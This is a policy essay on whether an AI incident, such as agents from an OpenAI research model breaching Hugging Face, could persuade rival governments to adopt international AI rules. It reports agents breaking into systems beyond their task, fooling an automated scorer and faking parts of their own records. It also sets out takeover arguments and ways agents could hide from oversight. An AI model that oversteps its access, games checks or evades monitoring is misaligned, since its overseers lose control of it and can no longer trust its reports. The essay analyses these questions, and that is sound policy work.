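In August 1986, four months after the explosion at Chernobyl, Soviet scientists presented their account to a meeting of experts in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA, based its first report on what they said. The group mostly blamed the reactor's operators, who had supposedly broken a series of rules while running a safety test.

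After new Soviet investigations had brought out more facts, the group published a revised report in 1992 that gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The control rods that were supposed to stop the reaction had graphite sections below them. As the rods entered the core, the graphite pushed out water that had been absorbing neutrons, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. The operators may have set off the final surge in power by pressing the emergency shutdown button.

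A test at another Soviet reactor had revealed this effect in 1983, but the Chernobyl operators did not know how dangerous it was. Some actions that the first report had called violations had not broken any rule in force at the time. The 1992 report still criticized the operators, but it also blamed the designers and a wider lack of concern for safety.

Competent people from several countries wrote the first report. They went wrong mainly because their facts came from a government that had designed the reactor and had reason to blame the reactor's staff. The investigation at OpenAI had a similar weakness, though it had much better access to original records.

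The first official account of an AI incident deserves some caution, even when it comes from an international body. A later correction may not favour the side that expects to benefit from it. At Chernobyl, the correction shifted blame from people towards the machine. Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins changed in the same direction within two months, from an operational failure to reckless behaviour by the models. Another investigation could just as easily find that an apparently rogue agent was following a badly written instruction.

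Governments can't always wait six years for the better account. The two nuclear conventions of September 1986 were based on the mistaken account, but this did little harm, because a duty to warn neighbouring countries makes sense whatever caused the accident. A rule about reactor design or operator training would have been much more likely to address the wrong problem.

### What companies have to report

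American state laws and the EU's AI Act require reports of some AI incidents, and an investigation often begins with a report. But these laws do much less to make sure the reports are true.

| Law | Deadline for a report | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The developer's account of the incident and its cause |
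| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The same |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | The developer's account, unless the European Commission decides to examine it |

The breach of Hugging Face probably fell outside American reporting laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm to people or enormous damage to property. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

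In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived anyone, and thought the increased risk would be the hardest part to prove. The investigation a month later did not make the question of deception much easier to answer. The agents worked hard to deceive an automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A court might have to decide whether fooling a company's software counts as deceiving the company. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the incident did not reach the state's threshold.

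The fourth category is also circular, because a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether it must file a report, even though reports exist largely to establish such facts. The report itself needs to contain little more than the date and a short description. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't easily compare them with other evidence.

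LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. Illinois will require annual independent audits, but these are a poor substitute for an investigation that starts while the evidence is fresh. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would, if passed, override all three states' rules on incident reporting.

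OpenAI reported the breach to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* questions how far the law requires such reports. Developers of the most powerful models must report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, though, that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission has drafted guidance on these terms, but only for a separate duty that applies to high-risk AI systems.

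European law offers one route to independent verification. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce demands for documents from developers of general-purpose models, and to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But it doesn't have to use these powers after an incident, and the law doesn't require an outside investigation.

The US government has begun to build its own system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a White House task force that is designing a way for companies to report incidents. In October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and look for root causes. The guidance covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that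 compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected, so it would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach.

One of Hoefer's examples is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way during May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and under voluntary rules the public depends on companies choosing to report such incidents.

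A candid incident report can cost a company money, because an account of exactly what engineers knew and when is also useful to anyone suing the company. Aviation deals with this partly by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. GovAI proposes trial "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. Too much protection would make it harder for victims to hold a careless company responsible.

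### An investigator that rival powers would believe

An incident meant to justify international AI rules needs an investigator whose findings the US, Chinese and EU authorities would all believe. None of the existing candidates seems likely to qualify.

| Candidate | Main strength | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Works closely with the American companies | Belongs to one of the rivals |
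| UK AI Security Institute | Long experience of testing advanced models | A close American ally, and its own tests have led to incidents |
| European AI Office | Legal power to demand information | Washington objects to European regulation of American companies |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members from many countries, including the United States and China | No power to investigate, and opposition from Washington |
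| International network of AI institutes | Governments' own technical experts | China was not a founding member |

The UN panel's membership comes closest to what independent verification needs. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and its 40 experts serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. But its job is to summarize existing research on AI's risks and benefits, as the UN's climate panel does for climate science, and it can't demand a company's logs. The United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026, so the US government would have a ready excuse to ignore its findings.

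The network of AI institutes has more of the right skills. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, and has run joint tests of AI models. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and put more emphasis on measurement. But it cannot force companies or governments to cooperate, and a finding that a Chinese model had caused an accident would come from a group made up mostly of China's rivals.

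The search for the origin of COVID-19 shows that even capable scientists can settle very little when they depend on the government they are investigating. In early 2021, an international team organized by the World Health Organization spent four weeks in China, two of them in quarantine, and wrote a joint report with Chinese scientists. The report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The organization's director-general then said the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed more investigation. The United States and 13 other countries also criticized the lack of access.

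A joint team for each incident may be more realistic than a permanent body, and aviation has used such teams for decades. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that built, registered and operated the plane can each send a representative. If governments had applied the same rules to the Medicare breach, Australia would have led, with an American representative and engineers from OpenAI to advise. For an incident between the United States and China, each side could appoint some of the investigators and publish a dissent.

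Secrecy would be the main obstacle, since neither government would want the other's experts examining its best models. But Wijk and colleagues used transcripts, messages and interviews to reconstruct most of what happened at Hugging Face, without running the research model or seeing its weights. A joint team could probably establish what an agent did in much the same way, and compare the developer's logs with the victim's. To find out why training produced such an agent, the team would need the kind of access METR asked for, which a rival power is much less likely to get.

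## Could one incident have all six features

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI incident has a 50% chance of having each of the six features, independently of the others. The chance of having all six is then 0.5⁶, which is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. At that rate, it would take about 44 incidents to give an even chance that at least one had all six. If the chance of each feature were 80% instead, an incident would have a 26% chance of having all six.

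A 50% chance is far too high for severity, because most AI incidents do little damage. If one incident in 100 were severe and the other five features stayed at 50% each, the chance of an incident having all six would drop to about 0.03%. It would then take roughly 2,200 incidents to have an even chance of at least one with all six.

### Why the features are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities like this works only if the features are independent, and they aren't. Some tend to occur together. For example, complete logs help investigators attribute an incident, judge whether it would have happened anyway and check the developer's account, so good logs can provide much of what three of the features require. Other features tend to make each other less likely.

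If the features aren't independent, we can infer very little about the probability of all six occurring together from their separate probabilities. If each feature is present in 80% of incidents, the share with all six could be anything from zero to 80%. It would be 80% if the same 20% of incidents lacked all six features, but it could fall to zero if different incidents lacked different features, because six features each missing from 20% of incidents add up to 120%, enough for every incident to lack at least one.

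If each of the six features appears in half of incidents, independently of the others, any two occur together in 25% of incidents and all six in 1.6%. If one pair conflicts and occurs together in only 10%, the chance of all six falls to 0.6%, and the number of incidents needed for an even chance of at least one with all six rises from 44 to 111. A second pair with the same conflict would raise it to 277.

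### Where the features conflict

Developers record nearly everything a model does during a test, because they run the test to get those records. That is why OpenAI could give investigators so many transcripts. But an incident during a hacking test is easy to dismiss as staged. An incident involving an agent doing ordinary work for a business looks more genuine, but it usually leaves fewer records.

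*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging every input and output for each part of an agent system, and keeping the logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. These logs contain a lot of customers' private information, so companies have a legitimate reason to keep less. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence is often spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of other software, none of which can see all of it. It cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, finds that there is no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents.

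This conflict is probably the easiest to fix, since better logging rules would resolve much of it. The Medicare breach also shows that an incident can be both spontaneous and well recorded. The agent had a harmless research task, and OpenAI had records because it was running the agent itself. Such incidents may be most likely to come from developers' internal use of their own agents, but outsiders then depend on the developer to show them the records.

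Severity conflicts with attribution and counterfactual contribution. Important systems have several layers of protection, so a very damaging accident usually happens only when several things go wrong at once, and each of them can be blamed instead of the AI. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. In its final report, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to "many interacting factors", including gaps in voltage control, sudden drops in output and power plants that disconnected one after another.

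By then people had already made the blackout part of an older argument. According to Maturana and Blackburn (2026), it had raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, while the government and some experts denied that either had exposed the grid to a blackout. A report that lists many causes is unlikely to end a dispute like that. If the report had also listed AI agents as a cause, an opponent of international AI rules could have accepted all of its findings and still blamed the voltage controls.

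The same case is more encouraging about verification. The 49-member panel included energy regulators as well as grid operators, and was chaired by experts from two operators that the blackout hadn't affected. A sceptic might object that the industry's own association published the findings, but nobody had to rely on the word of one Spanish company. But the work took almost 11 months, and the European countries involved share a grid and already had procedures for working together.

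Rivals may never get that far when harm crosses a border between them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organization, in which about 50 people played the president's senior security advisers. Roughly a third were current or former US officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

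The participants wanted different responses depending on the culprit. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and call for moves to deter China elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They recognized that the United States could hardly do both. A government that blamed the wrong culprit in the first week might therefore destroy the cooperation investigators would need to establish the mistake.

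### Five scenarios and a real case

The table scores five imaginary incidents and the breach of Hugging Face. "Strong" means the matching excuse would sound strained, "partial" means a sceptic could make a reasonable case for it, and "weak" means it would mostly hold up. The scores are judgments about a typical version of each scenario.

| Incident | Attribution | Counterfactual contribution | Severity | Cross-border damage | Spontaneous origin | Independent verification |
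|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway agents cause a power failure in several countries | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| A person uses AI to help cause a pandemic | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| AI trading systems cause a financial crash | Partial | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| An autonomous weapon fires across a border | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak |
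| A developer discovers agents running covertly on its computers | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial |

**Power failure.** Millions of people in more than one country would notice a blackout immediately, and nobody would have set the agents up to cause it. Grid operators' records would show what failed and when, but only the developer's records could show why the agents acted. Grids also fail without AI, as they did in Spain and Portugal, so people would argue about whether the agents had caused the failure or merely triggered one that was already likely. In RAND's exercises, participants learned after one fictional week that AI agents were responsible. The experts investigating the blackout in Spain and Portugal took until October to publish even a preliminary report.

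A **pandemic** would do enormous damage, but investigators might never find the AI's part in it. If they did, they would probably also find a person who had asked the AI for help. RAND also ran ten sessions of an exercise, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escaped by accident. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found that the participants' advice depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. The participants were told that an AI had generated the virus, but they still disagreed about how much AI adds to what people could do without it.

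*If Anyone Builds It* suggests how AI companies might explain away a terrorist attack carried out with AI help. They could say the danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

**Financial crash.** Exchanges keep detailed records that regulators can demand, but a crash results from many traders reacting to each other. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Nearly five months later, regulators published an explanation that centred on one large automated sale. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash. An AI-driven crash would be at least as complicated, and markets crashed many times before AI, so it would be especially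 hard to show that the crash would not have happened without AI.

If the incident involved an autonomous weapon, the wreckage would usually show whose weapon it was. It would be much harder to establish whether the software or an officer chose the target. A government would rather admit to a faulty machine than to an attack, so people would suspect it of blaming the software for an officer's decision, the reverse of the usual suspicion. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. India first blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own and later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. No AI was involved, but an investigation of an autonomous weapon would probably meet the same secrecy.

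**Covert agents.** The developer would know whose agents they were, unless the agents had damaged the logs, and no human intruder would have done the same. But people outside the company would have lost nothing they could see. Part of this scenario has already happened. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed in early July that it had fixed the problem. Axios also reported that agents later reached credentials for several of OpenAI's internal systems. This got much less attention than the attack on Hugging Face.

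The real case, at Hugging Face, has one strong feature, attribution. The agents' counterfactual contribution was partial because their speed and choice of target were unusual but their methods mostly weren't. Hugging Face was also an exposed target because, as a commentary that Willison linked to pointed out, much of its business is running models and code from strangers.

The power failure comes closest to having all six features. If we treat "strong" as a 90% chance of having a feature, "partial" as 50% and "weak" as 10%, and ignore the conflicts between features, the power failure would have about a 9% chance of having all six. The financial crash comes next with just under 2%, and the breach of Hugging Face would have had about 0.1%. These figures assume the event happens.

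The power failure would still lack proof that the grid would have stayed up without the agents, and an account of their behaviour that rival governments accepted. It would be more convincing if the agents' logs survived somewhere the agents couldn't reach, if the developer's own country lost power first, so that nobody mistook the accident for an attack, or if engineers could replay the failure in a simulation of the grid with the agents removed. Each of these details would also make the incident less likely.

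### Too weak to frighten, too capable to fail

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a different reason to doubt that a convincing incident will happen. He argued that only a narrow range of ability separates an AI too weak to do frightening damage from one too capable to fail if it tries to take over the world. AI development might pass through that range quickly. An AI within it would also probably realize that an attempt would likely fail, and wait.

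Kokotajlo's example of a sufficient warning was an AI, about as capable as a very smart politician, that escaped and took over North Korea before anyone stopped it. He thought such an event would most plausibly happen if an AI had little to gain from waiting and gambled on a tiny chance of success. He put the chance of something like this at about 5%.

One critic asked whether the range is narrow for humans. Hardly anyone could take over a country, but many people could kill others or terrify the public. The critic expected AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert well before any AI could take over the world. Others pointed out that an AI might fail because it knew too little about itself, for example by shutting down the data centre it was running on.

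Another reply is that the first AI to act will tend to be the one that most overestimates its chances. Suppose 1,000 hostile AI systems each need ten years to prepare a successful takeover. Their estimates of how long they need average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two thirds fall between eight and 12 years. The first system to think it was ready would act, on average, after about three and a half years. With ten systems, the first would act after about seven years, and with three, after a little over eight. Almost every such first attack would come too early and fail.

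This reply depends on the systems making *different* mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same estimate and so behave more like one system than a thousand. Copies are common in practice. For example, a single research model powered nearly all the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. The system that acts first may also be the least competent, so its attack could look too weak to take seriously.

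The incidents of 2026 count against part of Kokotajlo's argument. AI agents have broken into real organizations and alarmed governments without coming anywhere near taking over the world. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents was in January, so AI has been in the range between harmless and unstoppable for most of the year. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes a similar point about AI development in general, arguing that the old assumption that there would be no warning looks weaker now because AI is much better at some things than others and progress may be gradual.

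But the incidents are weak evidence about whether a hostile AI would wait. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score on a test and showed no sign of seeking power. An AI seeking power would have much more reason to be patient. The incidents also fell far short of Kokotajlo's standard for a warning, which was to change the minds of more than half of the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the breach the first known case of a company losing control of its AI this badly, but says it still hasn't had the attention it deserves.

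*If Anyone Builds It* gives a more recent version of the argument, in which a superintelligence gives no warning, so any warning must come from a much weaker AI. People may then fix whatever was wrong with the weaker one. OpenAI responded to the breach partly in this way, planning stronger isolation, more monitoring, changes to training and a better process for handling incidents. These repairs are sensible, and a company would make them whether or not it expected them to work on a far more capable AI.

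### Later incidents may be better hidden

Ajeya Cotra worries that the breach may be the clearest warning we ever get, partly because the agents made so little effort to hide. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra said they were "completely uninterested in covering their tracks from humans". The public might never have heard of the agents if they hadn't also attacked an outside company.

Cotra expects later agents to pay more attention to people, perhaps because companies will use human judgment more in training. Such agents could take a developer's computing power or corrupt the training of its next models without outsiders noticing. If they altered the logs, an investigation might not help much. Models may also switch from reasoning in English to reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read. Investigators would then have to ask another AI what had happened, and couldn't check its answer.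 In August, Cotra thought that within six months leading models would probably be *able* to set up a hidden operation inside a company.

Some evidence already supports this worry, since the agents faked small parts of their own records. OpenAI's technical report also disclosed that on May 26, agents in an unrelated project used other people's exposed Hugging Face accounts to set up a small application on the platform. The public learned of this three months later.

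However, a large conspiracy is hard to hide. OpenAI's agents drew attention to themselves in early July by overloading one of its services. To stay hidden, an operation would have to be much smaller or much better disciplined. Developers are also looking harder than before. Anthropic's large search of its own transcripts was reassuring, though it could only find what the transcripts recorded.

The known incidents were noisy, but this isn't very reassuring, because noisy incidents are easier to find. Suppose 50 noisy and 50 hidden incidents occur, and investigators find all the noisy ones but only five of the hidden ones. About 91% of the 55 known incidents would then be noisy.

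Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, took a more hopeful view in a 2025 conversation with Cotra, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan expected clear signs before it was too late, and said that if none appeared, the most likely reason would be that people weren't measuring the right things. Cotra worried that powerful AI systems might coordinate to undermine human control, so people couldn't count on some of them to keep the others in check. A year later, OpenAI's agents did coordinate against a scorer. Both Narayanan and Cotra want much better measurement, so they disagree less than they seem to, but if Cotra is right, AI systems could target the measurements too.

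### Can several partial incidents do the job?

Even if no single incident is likely to have all six features, several together might. The incidents of 2026 already have some of the features between them.

| Feature | Best example so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear attribution | Hugging Face breach | Little |
| Large counterfactual contribution | Medicare breach: no person was trying to get in | The site had a flaw that a person could also have used |
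| Severity | Theft of Mexican government data | A human criminal directed it |
| Cross-border damage | Medicare breach | The damage was tiny |
| Spontaneous origin | Medicare breach; deletion of PocketOS's database | Little |
| Independent verification | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI controlled the scope |

Several incidents that have all six features between them aren't necessarily as persuasive as one incident that has all six. If one incident was severe and another was spontaneous, an opponent can correctly reply that the severe one was a crime and the spontaneous one was trivial. A series becomes persuasive when its incidents seem to have the same cause and the excuse for each one doesn't work for the others.

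Aviation has a good example. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Much of the early discussion was about the airline's maintenance and the pilots' actions, and the model kept flying. In March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The airline, pilots and mechanics were different, but the flight path looked similar. Within days, regulators around the world had grounded the model. Neither crash alone had ruled out a local explanation, but it was hard to believe that two such similar crashes had unrelated local explanations.

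The AI incidents have some of this variety. According to The Decoder, METR found agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, so the fault doesn't lie with OpenAI alone. The Medicare breach wasn't a hacking test, and the deletion at PocketOS didn't happen at an AI developer. Most of the incidents can still be excused by saying that companies gave agents too much access and watched them too little, which may well be true. That excuse would be less convincing if agents did similar damage at a company that everyone agreed had been careful.

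People need comparable records of incidents to judge whether the incidents have a common cause. Sidhu and colleagues found that databases and laws define AI incidents differently, that some leave out near misses, and that nobody has settled whether a recurring fault counts as one incident or many. So a supporter of international AI rules could count each of the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents separately, while an opponent could count them all as a single mistake. The AI Incident Database offers several classification systems, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries.

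The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sets out warning levels for loss of control, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental failure of the means of control. It lists documented events as evidence, starting with the breach of Hugging Face. With a scale like this, people can say in advance which level would change their minds, and they can give a minor incident some weight without calling it a turning point. The scale would be more persuasive to opponents if some of them had helped write it, because the institute was already studying loss of control as a danger.

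A series of incidents has drawbacks that a single shock doesn't. People get used to incidents that become slightly worse each time, and the series may take too long to become convincing. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* points out that a warning is only useful before the point of no return, which people might pass without noticing.

The 2026 incidents fall furthest short on severity, and more incidents like them won't change that. A hundred break-ins that did little damage are good evidence that agents break into things, but also that such break-ins usually do little damage. Safety engineers use near misses to estimate the risk of a serious accident, but this works only when the minor and serious events have the same causes. A supporter would have to show that the agents that read a few files on an Australian server could have shut down a hospital by the same means,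 and that they didn't only because of luck or because they didn't try. Researchers could test this on copies of real systems without waiting for anyone to get hurt, but opponents could then say that the severe part was staged.

Even so, a series of incidents is more likely than a single incident with all six features. A series could be enough if it included one severe accident that lacked a few of the features, and a well-documented run of smaller ones that made the obvious excuses for the severe one hard to believe. If the multi-country power failure happened, for example, investigators might not be able to prove that the agents had acted without orders. They could persuade people much more easily if there were already records of the same kind of agent acting without orders in a dozen less important places.

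## Would agreement on the facts bring agreement on international rules

Suppose American and Chinese investigators publish a joint account of a severe AI incident and every government accepts it. The governments could still disagree about what to do, because the account covers only what happened. To choose a remedy, they would also have to predict what each one would achieve and decide how much they care about each result.

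Two ministers could agree that AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in the next 20 years, and that a treaty would cut this to 4%, but still disagree about the treaty because they disagree about the institution enforcing it. Both might worry that this institution could become a worldwide tyranny, which they consider as bad as the disaster. One might think the treaty would add one percentage point to the chance of tyranny, which is less than the six points of risk it removes. The other might think it would add eight points, so the treaty would do more harm than good.

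The ministers may also disagree because their values differ. Suppose both think the treaty would add four percentage points to the chance of tyranny, but one considers tyranny twice as bad as the disaster. That minister will count the four points as eight and vote against the treaty. No investigation of an AI incident can settle how bad tyranny is compared with the disaster.

### One incident, five remedies

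People who accept the same account of the Hugging Face breach can use it to argue for at least five different policies.

| Remedy | Argument from the breach |
|---|---|
| Global treaty | Competition pushes every company to test dangerous agents quickly, so one rule must slow them all |
| National regulation | One careless company caused the breach, and its own government can punish it |
| Stronger AI defences | Attackers will soon have agents like these, so defenders need better ones |
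| More open-weight models | Hugging Face needed one because commercial models refused to help |
| Faster race | Rival countries will build such agents too, so one's own country must stay ahead |

Each argument needs a premise that the breach doesn't establish. The case for a treaty depends on rivals complying with it. The case for stronger defences depends on AI helping defenders at least as much as attackers, but according to Perrigo, Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that attackers have a built-in advantage in both cyberattacks and biological attacks. The case for a faster race depends on the leading country being safer, but in this breach the leading country's agents attacked one of its own companies.

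Agreement on rules also depends on what each remedy would cost. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Someone whose pension is invested in that market may accept every fact about an incident and still think a slowdown costs too much.

### Why a severe incident can strengthen opposition

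Emergencies tend to expand governments' powers. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government later relied on one section to collect millions of Americans' phone records, and Congress didn't end that programme until 2015. Someone who fears concentrated power will expect a treaty written in the weeks after an AI disaster to have similar flaws.

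Suppose a severe incident doubles both ministers' estimate of the danger, from 10% to 20%, and they think a treaty would cut it to 8%. The treaty would now remove 12 points of risk instead of six. But the minister who opposed the treaty also expects frightened governments to give the enforcement body much wider powers, and raises their estimate of the added risk of tyranny from eight points to 16. To this minister, the treaty now adds four points of risk overall instead of two, so they oppose it more strongly even though they think AI is twice as dangerous as they did before.

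Wilkinson and colleagues see a crisis as an opportunity partly because it weakens the people who can block decisions, but someone who fears global tyranny would see those people as a safeguard.

Wilkinson and colleagues recognize the danger and recommend that governments define emergency powers in advance, with judicial limits, public scrutiny and strict transparency. This should reassure some opponents, but it will be less convincing to anyone who expects governments to ignore such limits in an emergency.

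### What followed the Hugging Face breach

The responses to the breach offer a partial test of whether shared facts lead to shared policies.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Does it cite the breach? | Did those behind it change position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's open-source alliance | July 27 | Yes | No clear sign |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 28 | No | A few supporters did |
| Letter from 15 state attorneys general | Early August | Yes | No clear sign |
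| Sanders and Casar's bill | September 23 | Its sponsors cited recent AI hacking | No, both were already critics |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September | Unclear | Slightly, in what they said |
| California's lawsuit | November 16 | Yes | No clear sign |
| Manchester Compact | November 30 | Unclear | No clear sign |

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that closed AI tools blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the breach when speed mattered most, because they could not tell attackers from defenders. It warns policymakers that blanket restrictions on open models would weaken defences and concentrate power in a few companies. Most supporters of international rules would reject the lesson Nvidia drew. The alliance began with more than 100 partners, including Hugging Face and JFrog, whose software the agents had escaped through.

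Government policy was partly responsible for those refusals. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had required companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them. An opponent of international AI rules can therefore cite the breach as a case where regulation hurt the victim.

Nvidia also sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Hugging Face had long supported such models, so neither had to change its position. Amodei's main objection to open weights, that developers can't revoke or update a model once people have downloaded it, also predates the breach. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) called the breach a live test of this objection, but it was an odd test because the attack came from closed models and the victim got help from an open one.

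**Pacing the Frontier**

The day after Nvidia announced its alliance, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out that the same companies had championed open models days earlier. OpenAI had signed a letter defending open-weight models and now endorsed the employees' appeal. The two positions are compatible, but pacing becomes harder once anyone can download a leading model and develop it further.

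thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the full text of the request. It doesn't mention the breach. The signatories' stated reason was that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The breach may have encouraged people to sign, but the campaign didn't depend on it. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause AI development on June 4.

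The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves their public comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. They could all sign the letter because they were asking only for the option to slow down.

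Nate Soares, a prominent supporter of halting AI development, criticized this vagueness. He thought readers would take the phrase "emerging risks" to mean AI models that hack companies, while many signatories meant human extinction.

American states used the laws they already had. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, told OpenAI to preserve all its material about the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California began its own investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. Bird is a Republican and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat. Both could act without taking a position on superintelligence, because a company's duty not to endanger or mislead people applies regardless.

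Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported OpenAI's reply that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI company had identified. That reply may help OpenAI in court, but it also lets supporters of wider regulation argue that if every company has the problem, suing one of them won't solve it.

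The lawsuit could also produce better evidence. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. A court can order a company to hand over documents that it wouldn't give to invited researchers. A national case might therefore supply some of the independent verification that supporters of international rules need, even though California isn't asking for such rules.

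The fines alone would probably not change much. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices.

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a permanent national ban on superintelligence, citing a series of hacks by "rogue" AI models (Slashdot, *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings*, 2026). The bill they unveiled on September 23 would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*,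 2026).

The hacks gave Sanders and Casar a new argument for a position close to the one they already held. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, described both as leading critics of AI companies. Sanders had been the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building AI data centres. Their bill shows that a strict remedy can be purely national, since it would bind companies in the United States but leave a Chinese company free to keep pursuing superintelligence.

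The United States and China took a smaller step in September, when they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this.

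There is little public evidence that the breach of Hugging Face caused any of this. Still, "joint guardrails" is a notable phrase from a president who had called international oversight a globalist scheme. A channel for incidents appeals to people with very different values because it doesn't require either government to limit its AI or admit inspectors. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly expect narrow technical crises to lead to cooperation more easily than broad ones.

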